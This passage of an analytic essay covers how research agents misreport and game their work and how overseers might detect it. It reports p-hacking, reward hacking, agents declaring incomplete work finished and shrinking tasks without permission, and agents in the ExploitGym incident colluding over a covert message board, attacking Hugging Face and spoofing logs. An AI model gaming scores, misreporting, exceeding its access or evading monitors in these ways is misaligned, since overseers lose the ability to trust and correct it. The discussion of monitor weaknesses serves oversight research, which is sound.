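| Simulated trial | GPT-6-Luna | 98% (97 of 99) | 76 |
| Three real experiments, no real treatment | GPT-6-Luna | 97% (99 of 102) | 69 |

Claude's rate is about what one would expect from testing every outcome and reporting the best. GPT-6-Luna must have searched further, for example by testing subgroups or adjusting for different variables. The real outcomes are correlated, so the agents may have needed even more tests than the table shows.

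The agents' programs were otherwise sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses on thousands of new datasets with no effect, between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, as expected. The false findings came entirely from choosing the analysis after seeing the data. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests, but this failed because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

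Selection also distorts results when there is a real effect. In another version of the simulation, the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points after a year and also improved three related outcomes. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result every time, but in 12 of 99 cases it chose an outcome that the programme hadn't affected.

Older models were easier to bias by assigning them a political view. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment in which agents with assigned political views test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent found a significant effect that matched its assigned view. Yet GPT-6-Luna found a significant result in 97 of the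 99 simulated trials. When it had no political role but had to lead a think tank's briefing with the most compelling finding, it openly tried to limit its own search. Reruns on parts of the data showed that it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis when its result was significant.

Alizadeh et al. (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, also found little effect from a biased prompt. They ran Claude Code and Codex on a social science question, 20 times each with a neutral prompt and 20 times each with a biased one. The biased prompt didn't make either agent try more statistical models. The hypothesis was supported slightly more often with the biased prompt, in 5 runs instead of 2 for Claude Code and 4 instead of 3 for Codex. With so few runs, the study could easily miss a moderate effect.

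Agents don't always choose the more flattering result. Seven of 11 people expected p-hacking or cherry-picking in the two projects described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, but the agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Some collaborators thought that settling on a negative result too early was similar to reward hacking, because it let the agents finish the task with less work.

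*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on another benchmark, InnovationEval, trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluator removed the selection.

None of these experiments can measure how often agents select results in ordinary use. The rate of 54% to 98% applies to data with no effects and a prompt that asks for a finding. A researcher who specifies the exact analysis in advance gives the agent far fewer results to choose from. On the other hand, the experiments leave out researchers who see a disappointing result and ask the agent to try again.

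### Papers that don't match the work

Of the 135 papers in the test by Lee and colleagues, 114 failed the integrity check. The check was strict, so this doesn't necessarily indicate mass fabrication. Each paper faced about 18 integrity requirements and failed if it missed any of them. The failing papers missed about four on average. If meeting 90% of the requirements had been enough to pass, 31 papers would have passed instead of 21.

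The most common problem, found in 90 papers, was that the paper didn't match its code. In 85, some numbers contradicted the agent's own records, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't finished. GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed. Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% of the individual integrity requirements, compared with 60% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, so figures from older models are a poor guide to current ones.

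Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs. In 58, the agent accepted a limited check as proof that the work was complete, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, it recognised that a requirement wasn't met and carried on anyway, and in 21 it made the task smaller without permission. Most of this looks like carelessness, but calling work finished after recognising that it is incomplete is harder to excuse.

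Alfaqeeh and colleagues went on to test whether the unsupported numbers in these papers were inventions. They compared 256 numbers from 18 papers with the agents' files by hand:

| What they found | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The files support the number | 158 |
| The number is in the files but belongs to something else | 47 |
| The number is nowhere in the files | 6 |
| The number is a setting, not a result | 45 |

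One paper gave a standard deviation as if it were an average error. Another reported a "1.57" that came from a line recording how many seconds a step took. The sample included extra numbers that the team's software could trace. After adjusting for this, the team estimates that 81% of unsupported numbers were real numbers in the wrong place. The six missing numbers may not be invented either, since some came from earlier papers and the agent may have calculated others without saving them.

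Invented numbers therefore seem to be a small part of the problem, at least in this benchmark. MLR-Bench, an older benchmark, reported fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of its tasks. That figure can't be used to estimate how often agents invent results, because it also counts invalid experiments.

The number of failures also depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6-Astra, so it graded its own papers as well as the others. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude passed 12, whereas the official judge had passed 6, but both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's agents the most reliable. If the two judges disagreed at the same rate across all 135 papers, about 84 would fail by Claude's grading instead of 114. This estimate is rough because the 30 papers were not a random sample.

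Both studies compare each paper with the files that the agent left behind, so neither can reliably detect false files. If an agent wrote a program that generated plausible measurements and saved them as results, every number in the paper would match a file. The judge might notice this by reading the program, and it did flag two papers for typed-in results, but nobody knows how many cases it missed. The studies also cannot fully count analyses that the agent ran and then deleted, which may partly explain why selective reporting accounted for few of the recorded failures.

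## Could anomaly flags catch misbehaving research agents

One operator can start thousands of research agents at once, and nobody can read everything they produce. Overseers could use anomaly flags to decide which agents' work to read. But the flags for paper mills rely on assumptions about people, such as how fast they work and how differently two strangers write, and some of these assumptions fail for agents.

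### Output and computing time

An agent has no natural output rate because the operator decides how many copies to run. A thousand papers in a day therefore shows only that somebody paid for the computing, not that the research was fabricated.

Experiments still take time, though, so an overseer can compare the results an agent reports with the computing it used. Suppose an agent reports training a model ten times, but the logs show that one training takes two hours on its only graphics processor and that the whole run lasted five hours. At most two of the ten can have finished. This check needs no baseline of honest behaviour. It can raise a false alarm if the agent found a quicker method or reused saved results, and it misses an agent that runs every experiment and then misreports the results. It also can't catch p-hacking, because each extra analysis takes only seconds.

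Computing records can also reveal agents that use more computing than allowed. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) told agents to finish within 24 hours but let runs last up to 48 hours and use an extra graphics processor, to see which agents broke the limits.

A burst of activity in one place can also be a strong flag. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* describes a wiki that had received about 20 edits in ten years before agents made nearly 17,000.

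### Similar wording and identical numbers

Among agents, shared wording means nothing, because honest copies of one model write alike.

Identical numbers are more informative. Suppose that training a model from different random starting points gives accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and that agents report them to two decimal places. Two honestly reported runs would then match exactly about once in 180 times. But 1,000 runs of the same task form 499,500 pairs, so about 2,800 pairs would match by chance. A match on three independent measures with the same spread would occur about once in 5.6 million pairs, so it would be worth checking. Even that match may be innocent, because two agents that pick the same random seed, the number that fixes the random choices, can get the same results from the same code.

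### How OpenAI's message board came to light

The best-documented ring of agents formed in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. The ring wasn't doing research, but its members cooperated in secret to get a better score, as research agents might. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all downloaded software through the same internal store, Artifactory, and some began leaving messages there in folder names.

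According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent with an impossible task started the main board on 8 July. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

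METR's investigation didn't cover how the conduct came to light. OpenAI's technical report on the incident does, and it shows that there were several earlier warnings:

- In May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool detected an agent scanning the network. Staff traced the scan to agents that were using a message board, and decided not to stop the test.
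- On 4 July, heavy activity by agents made Artifactory unavailable. Staff found that someone had gained administrator access, took the system offline, and let the tests resume on 7 July.
- On 19 July, a security tool reported unusual requests connected with Artifactory. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

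Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion by then. It uses language models to sort security alerts, and several related signals revealed the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI wrote in its first account that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of OpenAI's own systems, but Hugging Face had gone public three days before the decisive alert.

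The alarms mostly worked. The main failure was the human response, since OpenAI's staff had found a message board two weeks before the attack and kept the test running. The alerts came from network traffic and system failures rather than scores, so an overseer who only looked for implausible results could have missed the whole episode.

### Testing for a ring

Ring detection is simple when agents are supposed to work alone, because even a single message between them justifies a check.

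If the operator allows cooperation, the overseer needs a null model, as with citation rings, and can easily get it wrong. The German wiki is an example. Agents that described themselves as OpenAI models used it as a message board for roughly two months in 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and passed each other answers to timed questions. A volunteer moderator noticed the posts and spent weeks deleting them by hand. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, then tested whether agents coordinated their edits:

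1. Find every pair of edits to the same page within 24 hours.
2. Count the pairs in which the two edits came from different agents.
3. Shuffle the agents' names across the edits 2,000 times and compare the real count with the shuffled ones.

The first attempt showed highly significant coordination (p ≈ 0.0005), but the program had discarded pairs by a single agent before shuffling. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore came from different agents, which no shuffle could match. With this mistake corrected and some general pages, such as the front page, excluded, 88.55% of 27,162 pairs came from different agents. This was significantly less than expected by chance, because agents often edited the same page several times in a row.

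The corrected test couldn't have detected much coordination anyway. It covered 606 agents, and if each had made the same number of edits, shuffling would put different agents in about 99.8% of pairs, a share that even perfect coordination could hardly exceed.

Reading the posts was more useful. Murtuza first searched for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply" and found 33 relevant edits. A search for words the agents actually used, such as "relay" and "cohort", found 4,320, or 31.6% of the total.

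Research agents might also endorse each other's work, for example as automated reviewers. An overseer could then adapt the test for colluding editors by counting, for each reviewer, how many approved papers later failed a rerun. Unlike a journal, the overseer wouldn't have to wait years for retractions.

### The normal spread of answers

An overseer needs to know what comparable runs produce before calling a result implausible. Researchers seldom have this information about human work because it is expensive to obtain. In one study, 29 teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a significant effect and nine did not.

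AI agents make such studies easy to run. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave each agent a hypothesis, the exact quantity to estimate and one of three datasets, which included the one on referees. They used four models and five sets of instructions, which ranged from sceptical of the hypothesis to openly encouraging p-hacking. Another model read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and judged 3,303 (67%) valid.

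Even the valid runs disagreed widely. On a question about television news and political views, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most encouraging instructions, depending on the dataset. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) also found that a model can give different results with identical settings. A single rerun that disagrees with a reported result is therefore weak evidence against it.

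The spread is much narrower if the method is fixed. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one of the 29 human teams, and the agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. An overseer could likewise give a suspicious paper's stated method to 20 fresh agents. If the paper's result fell far outside their range, that would suggest that the paper leaves out an important step or misreports the work.

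This test misses false results that look normal. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents recalled the published findings instead of analysing the data, which would put their answers in the middle of the range. Auditors can catch this in the run's log, and *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) advises them to check whether an agent read the source paper before "replicating" it.

The auditing model was a mediocre detector of biased instructions. The table gives the share of runs that it rejected:

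| Instructions | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 Coder 480B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 23% | 5% | 29% |
| Look for supporting analyses within normal practice | 53% | 41% | 82% |
| Search aggressively for support | 57% | 48% | 84% |

If a tenth of all runs had the most aggressive instructions and the rest had neutral instructions, only about 22% of the rejected runs would come from the aggressive group. The other rejections would not necessarily be mistakes, because neutral runs can have real faults. Each model also needs its own baseline, as each scientific field does for hyperprolific authors. A rejection rate of 29% would be normal for Qwen3 Coder and alarming for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the auditor, though, so it may have been lenient towards its own runs.

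### What overseers have that journals lack

A journal receives a finished paper, whereas an overseer can read the log of everything the agent did. Siow and colleagues built a detector that uses these logs. One language model reads the log in segments and proposes violations, then a model from another developer checks the evidence for each and looks for any the first missed. They tested the detector on 60 runs, averaging about 800 steps, that 17 AI researchers had also checked. It found 83.3% of the violations the researchers had marked, and 87.1% of its findings were correct, which is far better than most tests for fabricated papers.

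Logs can be wrong, however. ExploitGym agents developed a way to make the log record one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it noticed were small tests, and setting up the trick left traces in the log. According to OpenAI's report, no attempt the company observed had affected the logs its monitors see. METR's finding is more specific because it includes an example of an altered output in a transcript. Logs are safest if the system that writes them runs on a machine the agents can't reach.

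Readers also can't tell from a long log which step supports which claim. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) therefore proposes that agents record the evidence for each claim as they work. Without such records, a program can confirm only some of an agent's numbers, and the rest aren't necessarily made up, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues found.

Overseers can also rerun the work. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a system that compares a paper's claims with its code and then runs the code. Rerunning everything would be expensive, so *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* reserves full reruns for suspicious numbers that are cheap to reproduce and can't be settled by reading. Sometimes even the operator can't repeat a run. METR couldn't question the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

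The operator also knows which model produced each run and with what instructions, which outsiders have to guess. The researchers who investigated the wiki relied partly on the agents' descriptions of themselves and on internet addresses, about 98.5% of which belonged to Microsoft's cloud service. Within about a week of the wiki report, volunteers found more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), but they could only search public sites.

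Finally, overseers can plant test cases. To test audit agents, *DiscoveryAgent* altered 25 of 50 claims from an agent's research to inflate the results. Because the testers know which claims are false, they can measure both sensitivity and false alarms directly, whereas Sabel and colleagues had to estimate false alarms from old papers. But 50 claims are too few for a precise estimate. An auditor that raised no false alarms on 25 true claims could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 11%. Showing that the rate is below 2% would take about 150 true claims with no false alarms.

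An impossible task is another useful test, because an honest agent can't succeed at it. ExploitGym seems to have contained such tasks by accident. No model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Overseers who can't read every run could start with the tasks that no model has solved.

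### Judging runs side by side

Standard outlier-detection programs work poorly on agents' logs because, as *Trajectory Guard* (2026) found, they miss the meaning of what an agent does. A program trained to find anomalies in such logs reached an F1 of 0.88 to 0.94, but on artificial examples. General-purpose language models can read the logs, but *TrajAD* (2026) found that they struggle to tell faulty runs from normal ones.

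Comparing runs helps catch misbehaving agents. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote realistic records of coding sessions. After three software engineers checked them, 268 sessions with reward hacking and 249 without remained. Six models then judged the sessions one at a time or in groups of five or ten.

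The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single sessions and 63% on groups. These scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for hacked sessions and the F1 for honest ones, not the share of hacks caught. With this mix of hacked and honest sessions, coin-flipping would score about 50%. A detector that never flagged an honest session would score 45% if it caught about one hack in eight, and 63% if it caught about one in three. On single sessions, Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. It scored 34 points higher when given sessions in groups of ten.

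Most of the improvement in identifying the type of hack came from moving from one session to five. The models also did better when 90% of a group was honest than when 25% was, presumably because they could see what normal work looked like. They were much better at noticing tampered tests than misuse of tools or leaked information. They often excused a hack if the user had accepted the result or the agent had openly described what it did.

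The experiment used models from January 2026, and newer ones probably do better. It may also understate the benefit of comparison, because each session seems to have had its own scenario, whereas an operator can compare 50 runs of the same task.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* advises auditors to do the opposite and judge each run on its own terms. Comparing runs is a good way to choose which ones to read, but the verdict on a run should depend on what that run did.

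### Ten thousand runs

Suppose an operator has 10,000 runs, of which 50 involve misconduct. A flag catches 90% of these and wrongly marks 2% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No misconduct | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 flagged runs, about 18%, involve misconduct. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45%. The models that Deshpande and colleagues tested unanimously flagged 3.5% of honest sessions. That rate would produce about 348 false alarms. Even if the flags caught every bad run, only about 13% of them would be right.

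Unlike a journal, an operator can afford to check all 244 runs. METR spent about 400,000 dollars on computing to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, or about 300 dollars each. At that price, checking 244 runs would cost about 75,000 dollars, though most runs are presumably shorter and would cost less.

If a second check were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, it would leave about 41 bad runs and 4 sound ones, so 91% of the remaining flags would be right. A second language model reading the same log probably wouldn't make independent mistakes. The three best models in the side-by-side experiment agreed on 90.9% of their judgements even though all performed poorly, so they must have shared many mistakes. Rerunning the agent's experiment is a better second check because it uses different evidence.

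The calculation also treats runs as independent, but agents that communicate can misbehave together. Of 533 agents that were on the message board for at least four hours before the Hugging Face attack, over 90% joined the attack. When an overseer confirms one bad run, the runs that shared messages or files with it are much more suspicious than the rest. Hindawi's staff followed links between papers in the same way.

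### Objections and replies

If a model solves a task that no earlier model could, its score is as anomalous as that of a model that stole the answer, so an operator can't tell a new ability from cheating by the score alone. An operator who treats every record score as misconduct will waste time and may discard real discoveries.

To check whether a record score came from ability or cheating, the overseer can rerun the task after deleting answer files, cutting off the internet and moving the scoring program where the agent can't read it. The score should hold up if the agent has the ability, but not if it stole the answers. A somewhat lower score on the rerun isn't suspicious if the record was the best of many attempts. Results that a program can check, such as formal proofs, don't need a rerun.

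Misconduct that every copy of an agent commits is a more serious problem, because it won't look unusual. Siow and colleagues found at least one violation in 299 of 300 runs, by six models from six developers. On tasks from one benchmark of machine learning competitions, 88% of runs exploited the test files or the scoring program, so a search for outliers there would flag the 12% that did not.

These figures don't mean that 299 runs were fraudulent, because the detector also counts exaggerating a paper's contribution as a violation, and about one in eight of its findings is wrong. But they show that comparing runs with each other isn't enough. Checking runs against fixed rules avoids this problem. Siow and colleagues used a list of 14 kinds of violation, and an agent that tunes its method on the test files breaks the rules even if every other agent does too. Overseers can also compare runs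 with ones in which cheating was impossible. Using models from two companies, which *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* recommends, may not help, since at least 98% of the runs in each of Siow and colleagues' six setups had violations.

The hardest objection to answer is that if a developer penalises flagged runs in training, the model may learn to avoid the flag instead of the misconduct. Suppose a flag catches 90% of crude cheating and 10% of subtle cheating. If 45 of 50 bad runs are crude and 5 are subtle, the flag catches about 41. If training then reverses those proportions, it catches 9, and misconduct appears to have fallen by 78% although there are still 50 bad runs.

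Undetected cheating can also grow because training rewards it. OpenAI found that an agent in training had copied the hidden program it was supposed to recreate and been rewarded for it. Cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the main model behind the attack.

The ExploitGym agents had read the paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would search their transcripts for cheating. They tried to avoid this check, although OpenAI had never set it up. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed clear interest in tampering with transcripts.

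Overseers can respond by keeping some flags out of training and using them only to measure misconduct. If the flag used in training is raised much less often but the held-back ones aren't, the model has probably learned to avoid the training flag. Journals do something similar when they don't tell authors why software flagged a paper. A little evidence suggests that signals kept out of training stay useful. The ExploitGym agents tried to falsify their recorded actions but not their written reasoning, even though the reasoning would also have given them away. METR suspects this is because OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning, but isn't sure.

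Correcting agents while they work may have the same weakness as training. Siow and colleagues had a model watch 60 runs and tell the agents about violations as they occurred. The average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4. But they counted violations with a detector that uses the same model and checklist, plus a second model to verify the findings. Some of the improvement could come from agents fixing what the checklist covers and leaving other faults in place. Researchers could test this by having people who haven't seen the checklist examine a sample of the corrected runs.
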